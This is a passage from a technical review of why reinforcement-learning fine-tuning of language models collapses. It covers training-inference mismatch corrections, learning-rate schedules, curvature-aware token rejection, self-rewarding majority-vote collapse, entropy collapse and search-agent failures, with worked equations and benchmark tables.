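Yu and colleagues' displacement, the difference $\varepsilon$ between the engines' log-odds, suggests that the penalty falls mainly on tokens where the model is uncertain. For small $\varepsilon$, the two probabilities differ by about $p(1-p)\,|\varepsilon|$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 0.025 for a token with a probability of 0.5 but only 0.001 for one at 0.01 or 0.99. The uncertain tokens often include the points where one line of reasoning branches off from another. A model could reduce its penalty just by becoming more confident, even if $\varepsilon$ stayed the same. Comparing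 tokens of equal entropy, as Zhu and colleagues did, would show whether the engines' log-odds are actually closer.

### How much mismatch to tolerate

Liu and colleagues then applied the penalty only when the disagreement exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, performance improved up to a point and then declined. They call the range in which the mismatch does no noticeable harm the *discrepancy tolerance region*. This is consistent with the earlier finding that some runs with imperfect correction avoided collapse although a considerable mismatch remained.

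The full method, DC-GRPO, turns this into a constraint: maximise the reward while keeping the average disagreement at or below a budget $c$. It adjusts the strength of the penalty after every step:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(\bar\delta-c),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average absolute difference in probability over the batch, $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size, and fixed limits bound $\lambda$ on both sides. While the engines disagree too much, the penalty strengthens, and when they agree well enough, it weakens. Designers use the same technique, a Lagrange multiplier, for other constraints.

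For Qwen3-8B, Liu and colleagues set the budget at 0.0037, the initial $\lambda$ at 0.1 and the step size at 1. If the average disagreement rises to 0.0047 and stays there, $\lambda$ increases by 0.001 per step and takes 100 steps to double. The mechanism can therefore respond to gradual growth, but hardly to a jump within a few steps. The budget applies to the batch average, not to each token, so as long as $\lambda$ is above zero, the objective penalizes every disagreement, even when the average is within the budget.

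The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the trainer in BF16 throughout.

| Model | Sampler | GRPO | DC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | BF16 | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | BF16 | 69.0% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | FP8 | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 | 65.2% | 67.7% |

With the 8B model, the constrained run with an 8-bit sampler even beat ordinary GRPO in BF16. The true gains are probably somewhat smaller than those in the table. Liu and colleagues tried seven other settings on the 8B model with the BF16 sampler, which scored between 68.6% and 70.7%. All of them beat GRPO, but the default's lead came largely from an unusually high score on one exam, AIME 2025. Liu and colleagues also compared the constraint only with GRPO, so it is unclear whether it works better than importance weights, which are just as easy to add.

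The budget is the hardest setting to choose. If it is too low, the average mismatch never meets it, $\lambda$ rises to its upper limit and the penalty outweighs the reward. A budget that is too high lets $\lambda$ fall to its lower limit, which turns the method back into GRPO. Liu and colleagues used a different budget for each model (0.0050 for the MoE model) and compared four values between 0.0030 and 0.0040 on the 8B model. A designer would need to measure the normal mismatch of a new model and engine before setting the budget. The method adds little computation, at most one extra forward pass per step, which many systems already perform to obtain the old probabilities.

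*ACRL* (Fan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the mismatch within a chosen range instead of minimising it. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, it adjusts token weights based on the sign of the advantage and the direction of the disagreement, so it also resembles TRIAGE. With an 8-bit sampler, it matched the accuracy of BF16 training and outperformed importance sampling. It also increased the policy's entropy, so controlling the mismatch doesn't have to make a model more confident.

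### Improving the policy that users receive

Even if the trainer's policy improves, users may not benefit, because the deployed model normally runs in an inference engine. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, argue that the sampler's policy is therefore the one that training should improve. Let $J^{\pi}_k$ and $J^{\mu}_k$ be the expected rewards of the trainer's and the sampler's policies at step $k$. The sampler's improvement then has three parts:

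$$J^{\mu}_{k+1}-J^{\mu}_k=\underbrace{\big(J^{\pi}_{k+1}-J^{\pi}_k\big)}_{\text{trainer's improvement}}+\underbrace{\big(J^{\pi}_k-J^{\mu}_k\big)}_{\text{gap before the update}}+\underbrace{\big(J^{\mu}_{k+1}-J^{\pi}_{k+1}\big)}_{\text{gap after the update}}$$

For example, suppose the trainer's policy improves from 60% to 62% accuracy while the sampler's falls from 59% to 58%. The three parts are the trainer's gain (+2 points), its lead over the sampler before the update (+1) and the sampler's deficit after it (−4), so the sampler loses a point even though the trainer improved. Such losses are plausible because some early token updates moved in the wrong direction with ordinary engines, whereas *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports none with the exact engine.

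Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU), a method from Liang and colleagues, computes a candidate update and then either keeps or discards it. It computes the candidate using GRPO with truncated importance sampling, which approximates the trainer's improvement over the old sampler, the sum of the first two parts. It caps the importance weights at 2 and clips only the update ratio. When Liang and colleagues instead clipped the product of the mismatch and update ratios, clipping removed far more of the data and the model stopped improving.

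To make the decision, the system copies the proposed weights into the sampler, which then answers a batch of validation problems. The method estimates the gap after the update from these answers:

$$\hat T=-\,\text{mean}_i\big(r_i\,A_i\big),$$

where $A_i$ is the answer's advantage and $r_i$ is the geometric mean of its mismatch ratios. If $\hat T$ is below $-c$, the system restores the previous weights in both engines, along with the optimiser's state.

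Suppose the validation batch has two right answers with an advantage of 1 and two wrong ones with an advantage of −1. If $r_i$ is 1.01 for the right answers and 0.99 for the wrong ones, $\hat T$ is −0.01. The trainer assigns the right answers a higher probability than the sampler does, so part of its apparent progress may not carry over to the sampler. With a tolerance of 0.001, the system rejects the update. If the ratios are swapped, $\hat T$ is +0.01 and the system accepts it.

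The test doesn't check whether the new sampler is better than the old one, and Liang and colleagues state that it doesn't formally guarantee steady improvement, despite the word "monotonic" in the name. Comparing the two samplers' validation scores would be more direct but very noisy. With 512 answers and an accuracy of about 60%, the standard error of a single score is 2.2 percentage points, much larger than the change in accuracy from a typical update.

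The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two dense models trained with an 8-bit sampler. The learning-rate method, which halves the rate at intervals, comes from *Beyond Precision*.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 50.9% | Collapses or degrades |
| MIS on tokens | 63.4% | 51.7% | Collapses or degrades |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.7% | 52.2% | Collapses or degrades |
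| MIPU's proposal only (TIS) | 65.4% | – | – |
| GRPO with the acceptance test | 62.8% | – | No collapse |
| Full MIPU | 66.7% | 54.0% | Stable |

The acceptance test alone prevented collapse but lowered the score, because it can only reject bad updates, not produce better ones. Rejecting updates also slows the policy's movement, which might by itself explain the stability. Liang and colleagues checked this by rejecting updates at random. The random run still collapsed, even though it rejected 67.0% of updates, compared with 53.5% for the test over the same period. This is good evidence that it matters which updates are rejected. The TRIAGE experiments lack this kind of control.

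MIPU limits the damage from the mismatch by rejecting updates that fail a test for a particular warning sign. It does not remove the cause of the mismatch or counteract the mismatch itself, which kept growing during training in both models. Of the three methods, MIPU slows learning the most, because every step needs an extra batch of answers and each rejection throws away a whole step's work. Used with plain GRPO, the test rejected about 70% of updates in the first 500 steps. With a strict tolerance, it rejected nearly every update after about step 280, and the model stopped learning. Liang and colleagues therefore begin with a looser tolerance and tighten it over the first 100 steps.

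The argument for improving the sampler's policy also depends on how developers deploy the model. If they serve it with the sampler's engine and number format, the sampler's score is the one that matters. But a team may use an 8-bit sampler only to save time during training and then release the model in BF16. The trainer's policy may then be closer to what users receive, and optimising for the sampler would adapt the model to rounding errors that the released version doesn't have.

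## Is the size of the update the underlying problem?

A designer who doesn't know which part of an update is harmful can still make the whole update smaller. In *Beyond Precision*, Yaxiang Zhang, Yingru Li and colleagues argue that this treats the real problem. They think collapse is an optimisation failure, caused by steps that are too large for the quality of the gradient, and that the growing mismatch is one symptom of it. Two other groups attribute instability to the shape of the objective, without reference to the sampler.

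### A noisy gradient and a lower learning rate

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 of the DAPO problems. Each step used 16 answers to each of 64 problems and made one update. On the 4B model, validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch rose at the same time. With most forms of importance sampling, training lasted longer but then collapsed more completely than it did without correction. Only token-level TIS prevented the collapse.

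The gradient norm also rose. The true gradient should shrink as a model learns to solve its training problems, so the group infers that noise made up a growing share of the measured gradient. That is plausible, but the norm alone can't separate noise from signal. Comparing the gradients from two halves of a batch would help separate them, because independent noise differs between the halves.

Their case for a lower learning rate rests on a standard inequality. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $b$ the bias of the estimated gradient, $V$ its variance and $L$ a limit on how sharply the objective curves. One plain gradient step then changes the expected reward by at least

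$$\eta\Big(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\|\nabla J\|^2+\eta(1-L\eta)\,\nabla J\cdot b-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(V+\|b\|^2\big).$$

The first term is the progress from the true gradient and shrinks roughly in proportion to $\eta$. The last term is the loss from noise and shrinks in proportion to $\eta^2$. Suppose a step gains 0.5 units from the signal and loses 0.8 to noise, so the model gets worse. At a tenth of the learning rate, a step gains 0.05 and loses 0.008, so ten steps improve the model by 0.42.

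The middle term shrinks only in proportion to $\eta$, so ten small steps carry about as much of this bias as one large step. A tenfold lower rate should mostly delay a collapse caused by a steady bias such as drift, but it could prevent one caused by noise. Dong and colleagues' experiment with random token weights suggests that bias was the cause, although the experiment's noise was mild.

Zhang and colleagues kept the mismatch low with a tenfold lower learning rate. But a rate that low wastes time early in training, when larger steps do no harm, so they looked for a signal that would show when to reduce the rate.

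### Why answer length matters

The number of passes through the data was a poor predictor of collapse. The full run collapsed after about one and a half passes. With a quarter of the problems, the model collapsed later than in the full run, although it had seen each problem about six times by step 300. With 2.5% of the problems, it was still improving at step 300, after nearly 60 passes.

Answer length was more useful. In both models, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, near step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B one. The group supports the link to instability with a bound on the error in the uncorrected gradient:

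$$\|\nabla J_{\text{actual}}-\nabla J\|\le 2B\,\Delta_{\max}\,T^2.$$

$T$ is the answer length, $B$ the largest possible size of a token's score, and $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest total variation distance between the engines at any token. The bound grows with the square of $T$, so tripling the answer length makes it nine times as large. One factor of $T$ appears because differences at each token add up, so the engines' probabilities for whole answers can differ by up to $2T\Delta_{\max}$ in total. The other appears because the gradient sums $T$ scores, which together have a size of at most $TB$.

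The actual error may grow much more slowly than the squared-length bound. With rewards of 0 or 1, neither gradient can be larger than $TB$, so the bound is uninformative once $T\Delta_{\max}$ reaches 1. If the engines differ by 0.001 at the worst token, that happens at 1,000 tokens. For the related error in the training objective, Li and colleagues derive bounds that grow with $T^{1.5}$ or only with $T$, so tripling the length would multiply these bounds by 5.2 or 3. The squared-length bound is a reason to monitor length, but we can't use it to predict when a run will fail.

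Length also complicates the measurements. The paper defines its mismatch indicator as the absolute value of the summed log-probability gaps over an answer, averaged over the batch. Longer answers therefore raise it even if the engines disagree no more at each token. But the surge in length came almost 200 steps before the collapse, so it can't by itself explain a jump at step 300.

### Halving the rate after the surge

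The scheduler keeps the initial learning rate for one *decay period*, then halves it at the end of each period until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The group recommends a period of about 1.8 times the step at which response length surges. The damage takes time to build up, so training can continue at the initial learning rate for a while after the surge.

| Model and length surge | Decay period | Result |
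|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, step 110 | 125 steps | Stable |
| | 204 steps | Stable, slightly better |
| | 250 steps | Collapses later than without decay |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, step 90 | 100 steps | Little loss from the early decay |
| | 160 steps | Best result |
| | 204 steps | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declines |

The factor of 1.8 comes from these two related models, so it may not hold for others. The algorithm also takes the period as an input, so an engineer must first find the surge in the length curve. Starting too late can ruin the run, though an early start seems to do little harm.

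Both models reached higher peak accuracy with the schedule than with a constant learning rate, and the gradient norm and mismatch stayed under control. The schedule also stabilized a run in which masked importance sampling had failed. Training with token-level TIS was already stable, but adding the schedule raised validation accuracy and reduced spikes in the mismatch.

### Do smaller steps remove a cause or only slow the run?

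If the learning rate only set the speed, the run at a tenth of the rate would follow the same curve as the fast one, ten times more slowly, and collapse near step 3,000. Zhang and colleagues reply that the two curves have different shapes. The fast run improved quickly and evenly until it collapsed, whereas the slow one rose suddenly around step 1,500. This is evidence that the runs took different paths, but step 1,500 is only halfway to the predicted collapse.

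By the same reasoning, if a schedule only stretches the ordinary run over more steps, the run should collapse once its learning rates add up to the total that the ordinary run had reached at step 300. A run reaches that total near step 396 with a decay period of 204, but not until about step 1,156 with a period of 125, so stability over several hundred steps is much weaker evidence with the shorter period.

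When Liang and colleagues used an 8-bit sampler, runs with learning-rate decay still deteriorated eventually, so smaller steps seem only to have delayed this. Their random-rejection run also collapsed, which shows that slowing a run is not enough to keep it stable. That result doesn't refute the argument about step size, because the remaining updates kept their full size. Random rejection reduces progress and noise equally, whereas a lower learning rate reduces noise more than progress.

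The exact-sampler experiments are harder to reconcile with the view that step size is the underlying problem, because steps of the same size were safe when the engines' outputs matched. However, Zhang and colleagues found that an FP16 run collapsed much like the BF16 one and that the same schedule stabilised it, whereas Qi and colleagues' FP16 runs had been stable. Both results can hold if the small mismatch that FP16 leaves grows under some recipes and not others. Most plausibly, many of these collapses need both a mismatch and steps large enough for its effects to build up. Reducing either one can then prevent a collapse, so the success of a lower learning rate doesn't show that step size is the more basic cause.

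It is also unclear how large steps would increase the mismatch. One hypothesis is that they move the weights into sharply curved regions of the loss. This is now practical to test, because *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a curvature measure that needs fewer than ten forward passes, and applies it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. If the hypothesis is right, curvature should rise before the mismatch does. Even then, the loss can be sensitive to changes in the weights without being equally sensitive to rounding inside the network, so a designer would have to measure both.

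The runs with a decaying learning rate had higher entropy but a smaller mismatch than the ordinary runs. This contradicts a simpler explanation, based on Yu and colleagues' relation, that the mismatch ratios spread out because the model becomes less confident.

### Rejecting tokens by curvature

A lower learning rate shrinks useful and harmful updates alike. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, instead predict which tokens would push the model too far and drop only those. Their method, Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO), estimates two effects of a planned step $\Delta$:

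$$m_H=g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta,\qquad\qquad m_F=\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta.$$

The first is the expected change in the objective, where $g$ is the gradient and the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes. Ordinary gradient ascent ignores $H$. If the slope is 1 and the second derivative is −4, a step of 0.1 raises the objective by 0.08, but a step of 1 lowers it by 1. The second quantity uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ and approximates the KL divergence between the policies before and after the step. An update can leave the objective almost unchanged and still alter the policy a lot, which changes the answers the model learns from next.

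For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ and $F$ are far too large to store, so CAPO considers only the last layer, which produces the logits, and only the most probable tokens at each position. It computes the curvature only along the planned step. For each token, it simulates the step the optimiser would take and rejects the token if either estimate is outside its limits. This adds less than 3% to the time per training step.

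Melo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems under a cautious and an aggressive setting. The aggressive setting had five times the learning rate and a twelfth of the batch size (96 answers instead of 1,152). With this setting, GRPO, REINFORCE and a GRPO variant all learned quickly at first, then fell well below the accuracy of the untrained model, while CAPO remained stable. CAPO needed a thirtieth as many answers as GRPO under the cautious setting on the MATH dataset, and a ninth as many on the average of eight benchmarks. Much of this reduction comes from the aggressive setting, which CAPO can use without collapsing.

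CAPO rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and less than 2% later, so it did not work by slowing the whole run. The usual safeguards did worse. When the group reused each batch for two or five updates, standard clipping did not prevent collapse. Tighter clipping prevented it but lowered accuracy, as did a strong KL penalty.

The theory offers less support for CAPO than the experiments do. CAPO's guarantee of steady improvement requires every accepted step to have a predicted gain above a positive threshold, but the code accepts any predicted change between −0.01 and 0.01, including small decreases. The thresholds also needed tuning, and those for $m_H$ differed by a factor of 200 between the algorithms. The published ablations don't include random rejection of the same number of tokens, which would show whether using the curvature estimates to select tokens works better than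 chance.

These experiments show that large, noisy steps can ruin a model within 100 updates, even with answers of at most 1,024 tokens. They don't show that step size causes the slower collapses seen at ordinary learning rates, since cautious GRPO stayed stable here. They also don't rule out a contribution from the mismatch, which large steps might amplify. Repeating the aggressive setting with an exact sampler would separate the effect of step size from that of the mismatch.

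*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) describes a related method that uses the model's confidence in each token to soften overly sharp steps, and reports consistent gains over GRPO. Dong and colleagues found this kind of probability-based weighting risky in MoE models.

### Making the loss convex in the logits

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) takes up the question that Marek and Ryabinin also asked, why supervised fine-tuning is so much more stable than reinforcement learning. Its answer concerns how the gradient changes while an update is succeeding. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the target token's logit has size $1-p$, which shrinks as the token's probability $p$ rises. Under PPO, the gradient on a sampled token's logit has size

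$$|A|\,\frac{p\,(1-p)}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

until clipping sets it to zero. Take a token in a bad answer with an old probability of 0.9 and an advantage of −1. The gradient starts at 0.10. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.72, the usual lower limit, it has grown to 0.22, and then it vanishes. In the group's measurements, tokens with negative advantages produced much larger gradients than those with positive ones and dominated the updates.

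The paper's introduction attributes spikes to unlikely tokens, while its analysis finds that spikes typically occur at token probabilities near 0.5. Both can be consistent with the formula, because the gradient is largest at $p=0.5$ for a given old probability and grows as the old probability shrinks. If the probability of a token in a bad answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.5, its gradient is 25 times the advantage. Clipping doesn't block updates that correct such a rise.

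Such spikes occur only if the policy has changed since it generated the answers. With one update per batch, $p$ equals $p_{\text{old}}$ and the gradient is $|A|(1-p)$, which never exceeds $|A|$. The mechanism therefore can't produce such spikes in the single-update runs that collapsed in *Beyond Precision* and in the exact-sampler comparisons.

Unlikely tokens still matter in those runs because $1-p$ is largest for them. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) shows that they also tend to produce larger gradients throughout the network. With more updates per batch, likelier tokens can dominate instead. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the update ratios of unlikely tokens spread so widely that clipping removes many of these tokens, leaving likelier ones to determine the update.

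A loss is *convex* in the logits if it never curves downwards in any direction. If the network also responds almost linearly to small changes in its weights, following the gradient leads towards the best nearby solution. The supervised loss has this property and PPO's does not. Logits Convex Optimization (LCO) restores it by giving the model a fixed target for each update:

$$z^*_a=z^{\text{old}}_a+\frac{A_a}{\beta}.$$

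Here $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$, and $\beta$ controls how far the target is from the old policy. The model then learns to match the target, much as in supervised fine-tuning. In the earlier example, with $\beta=1$ and no change to the other tokens' logits, the target probability is 0.77. If the loss is the KL divergence from the target, the gradient starts at 0.13 and shrinks to zero as the model approaches the target.

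In the group's long comparison, PPO's gradient norm began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps. Its entropy surged and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell, while the KL version of LCO kept improving. On Qwen3-4B, the KL version scored 73.2% on MATH500, compared with 67.8% for PPO and 67.6% for GRPO. But LCO's main experiments used a larger reward model that scored every possible next token, which provides far more information than one reward per answer. With only a checker for the final answer, LCO scored 61.4% and GRPO 56.2% on Qwen3-1.7B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they scored 46.2% and 44.7%, a difference within the reported error.

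The comparison with PPO also doesn't isolate convexity, because a fixed target both changes the shape of the loss and limits how far each update can move the policy. A non-convex loss with the same target would be a better control. The group presents convexity as one of several factors, alongside noisy advantages and off-policy data, and states that LCO doesn't remove the others. With an ordinary checker, LCO builds its targets from the tokens the sampler drew, so it can't correct for tokens the sampler draws too often.

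## Which collapses have a different cause?

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* and its repetitions showed that the mismatch can cause a collapse, but not that it causes every collapse with similar curves. A collapse can also come from the reward, from noise in the updates or from the way GRPO divides credit within an answer, and these causes would remain even if the training and inference engines gave identical probabilities. They are easiest to distinguish from the mismatch when the model supplies its own reward, and hardest in agents that use tools, where another cause may itself enlarge the mismatch.

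### Rewards from the model's own majority vote

Reference answers are expensive, so some developers let the model grade itself. It answers each problem several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Accuracy often improves at first. Later the reward approaches 1 while accuracy falls, and in extreme cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every problem. In the collapses attributed to the mismatch, the reward fell along with accuracy, so developers can distinguish the two by checking whether the reward rises while accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers.

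The number of training problems matters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites an earlier study in which training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more, and offers an explanation. Take a problem with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the probability of the first. With three votes per problem and REINFORCE, the average update to the logit is proportional to

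$$F=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative below it, so on each problem the model moves towards the answer it already favours. By itself, this only makes the model more confident. But the problems share parameters, and some of these shift all answers in the same direction, for example by making one value more likely on every problem. If the model favours each answer on half the problems, the updates to this shared bias cancel. A chance imbalance breaks the cancellation, and the imbalance grows as long as the likelier answer has a probability below about 0.79 on most problems.

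Whether the model collapses depends on which happens first. With $N$ problems, each problem gets only $1/N$ of the updates, so a larger training set takes longer to settle. The shared bias receives a push from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. The critical number of problems is therefore roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance imbalance, $\lambda$ the strength of the shared bias, $F_0$ the initial value of $F$ and $F^*$ its maximum, about 0.096. In simulations with $\lambda=0.1$ and an initial probability of 0.62 for each problem's favoured answer, collapse set in at about 536 problems.

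Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. One version, designed so that any bias common to all inputs cancelled out, never collapsed. Restoring an adjustable shared bias brought the collapses back, and a stronger bias made them more frequent. This is good causal evidence, but only for a toy network, since Ding didn't test a pretrained language model. Forecasts based on the network's initial state were right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting a collapse. A bonus for balancing answers across inputs stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern took over.

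In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained real language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They kept a reward based on agreement but blocked the gradient on the final answer's tokens, so that training could change only the reasoning before it. Under ordinary majority voting, the answer tokens moved away from the reference model much faster than the reasoning tokens. With the gradient fully blocked, both stayed close to it. With partial masks, training was stable when the answer tokens kept 25% of their gradient, slowly deteriorated at 50% and quickly collapsed at 75%.

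On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the full method, which also refines the votes by comparing pairs of solutions, averaged 35.2% on nine benchmarks. Majority voting reached 32.6% at its best checkpoint, and rewards from reference answers gave 35.6%. Training with reference answers remained stable over ten passes through the data, so the self-generated reward probably caused the collapse. Correcting the engines' probabilities would not change which answers the model votes for.

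### Falling entropy

In an *entropy collapse*, the model becomes so certain that its answers to a prompt are nearly identical. The answers in most groups then get equal rewards, so learning stops. In the *CE-GPPO* (2025) experiments, entropy settled at about 0.06 under ordinary GRPO. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including tokens in good answers, clipping combined with the reuse of old answers, and premature confidence at a few decisive points.

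*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the role of clipping by using random rewards, which contain no information about the answers. Clipping at the lower limit raised entropy, and clipping at the upper limit reduced it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains this at the level of single tokens: the upper limit mostly blocks updates that would increase entropy, and the lower limit mostly blocks updates that would decrease it. Raising the upper limit, as DAPO does, therefore lets more entropy-increasing updates through.

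This remedy is hard to control. According to *What Broke & Why*, a higher upper limit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. In the *CE-GPPO* comparison, it kept entropy up, but entropy began to rise again around step 300, which may be a sign of too much exploration. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) varied the lower limit. Entropy rose throughout training when a token's probability could fall by only 10% before clipping, and dropped rapidly towards zero when the limit was 20% or more. Both extremes reduced accuracy. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective is just as hard to control. With a coefficient of 0.001, entropy still ended near 0.06, and with 0.003 it exploded (*CE-GPPO*).

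Clipping can't explain every case, either, because it rarely acts when the update ratio stays near 1, as happens with one update per batch (*STARE*, 2026). *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that accumulated sampling noise can cause collapse without clipping. Suppose a model trains on its own samples and every sample earns the same reward. The average update is zero, but each actual update moves the probabilities a little at random. Under a condition on how entropy depends on the weights, these movements reduce entropy on average, and they accumulate because the next samples come from the altered policy.

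A common explanation for falling entropy is that the model draws likely tokens more often and so reinforces them more. Huang, Yan and colleagues tested an alternative explanation by giving every sample a reward of −1, so that training punished likely tokens most often. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and are trained through their logits with a step size of 0.5. The model draws the first token 70% of the time, and punishing it moves the probabilities to 0.63 and 0.37. Punishing the second token, drawn the other 30% of the time, moves them to 0.82 and 0.18. Entropy starts at 0.611 and becomes 0.657 in the first case and 0.464 in the second, for an average of 0.599. It usually rises, but it falls on average because the less frequent falls are larger. The researchers observed such rare, pronounced falls in their experiment.

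The theory explains the beginning of an entropy collapse better than its end. With two possible tokens, small random changes to the logits lower entropy on average only while the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82. Above that, they raise it. This fits a simulation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that used rewards unrelated to the answers and no clipping. Entropy grew only if the policy was strongly skewed from the start.

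Entropy can also fall for a harmless reason. Huang, Yan and colleagues split the entropy of a model's answers to a prompt into three parts:

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the accuracy, $H^+$ is the entropy among right answers, $H^-$ is the entropy among wrong ones, and $h(\rho)$ is at most 0.69. In their measurements, $H^-$ was usually several times $H^+$. If $H^-$ is 60 and $H^+$ is 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 70% lowers total entropy from about 49 to 33, although the right answers are as varied as before. $H^+$ is therefore a better warning sign than total entropy.

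One remedy, *conditional KL regularisation*, penalises changes in the relative probabilities of right answers but lets their total probability rise. In an experiment that trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 20 passes over the MATH problems, it preserved the variety of right answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty and reached higher accuracy. The model trained without a penalty did better on problems like those in training but failed badly on the much harder Apex 2025 set.

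Low entropy doesn't always harm a model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) includes a 7-billion-parameter run whose entropy fell almost to zero early on, but the model solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems at the end. Accuracy in another run of the same size, which used a method meant to preserve entropy, dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every answer was then wrong, so most groups had no differences in reward for the model to learn from, which explains why the run didn't recover but not why its accuracy dropped in the first place.

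### Losing alternative ways to solve a problem

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) attributes late collapses to a loss of distinct solution strategies. In its experiments, accuracy dropped abruptly with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and with two kinds of divergence penalty. The models also became increasingly unable to use particular methods when prompted to, so they had lost abilities and not just changed their preferences.

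A strategy here is a group of answers that reinforce each other and respond alike to updates from other answers. If $U_i$ is the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, then $K_{ij}=U_i\cdot U_j$ measures how much reinforcing answer $j$ also reinforces answer $i$. On MATH-500, $K_{ij}$ was much higher for pairs of answers that used the same solution method than for pairs that used different ones, so the definition roughly matches the everyday meaning of "strategy".

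The explanation rests on two theorems. The first is that the three algorithms will very probably concentrate almost all the probability for a problem on one strategy, as long as accuracy holds up. The second is that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies, and this minimum increases with its accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li conclude that the number of usable strategies eventually falls below this minimum during training, and accuracy collapses. A fixed KL penalty can't prevent the concentration if one strategy's reward advantage is large enough.

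The weak point in this explanation is the claim that having fewer strategies leads to a collapse. A model with one reliable method for each problem seems able to keep its accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li argue otherwise by comparing quantities that grow with the number of strategies per problem, but they conservatively estimate that number at only four. They also report an exception on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test where the theorem's conditions fail, so concentrating on fewer strategies need not lead to a collapse.

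As a warning signal, they propose the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2},$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to the logits. The index is 1 if the answers' gradients are unrelated and $G$ if they are identical. In a GRPO run it passed the alarm threshold of 1.013 early and surged shortly before accuracy collapsed. The surge is informative, but an alarm that sounds early in training says little about when to intervene. Repetitive gibberish might also raise the index, whatever had caused it.

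In the proposed remedy, *Mesh Learning*, another language model writes short descriptions of four possible strategies for each problem, and the model in training generates a group of answers with each. A balancing term then holds back the strategies whose right answers have gained probability fastest since the start of training. It pushes each strategy down or up in proportion to how far its share of this growth is above or below 0.25, an equal share. If the shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the first strategy is 0.15 above and gets pushed down, while the others are each 0.05 below and get pushed up. When all four improve equally, the term has no effect.

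Training with Mesh Learning remained stable where the other methods collapsed, and Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best alternatives. That exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems, but the method also led on the other benchmarks. The descriptions alone did not help, since GRPO with them still scored 43.3%. The balancing term therefore matters, though it might work by restraining the policy in general rather than by preserving strategies.

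Huang, Xu and Li regard the collapse as intrinsic to these algorithms. The exact-sampler runs make this doubtful, because GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable in them for longer than the ordinary run took to collapse. But the models and problems differed, and nobody measured whether the exact-sampler runs had lost strategies without losing accuracy.

### Search agents that lose confidence in right answers

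An agent that answers questions with a search engine writes a query, reads the documents that come back, and then searches again or answers. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four Qwen2.5 models trained as search agents. Before the collapse, the probability of right answers first stagnated while the reward rose. Between about steps 60 and 120 it declined steadily, though the reward still rose and the gradient norm looked normal. Then it plunged and the gradients exploded. Deng and colleagues call this change in probability *lazy likelihood displacement*.

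It seems odd that rewarding an answer could make it less probable. To first order, the log-probability of a right answer changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+)\approx\eta\sum_j A_j\,(U_+\cdot U_j),$$

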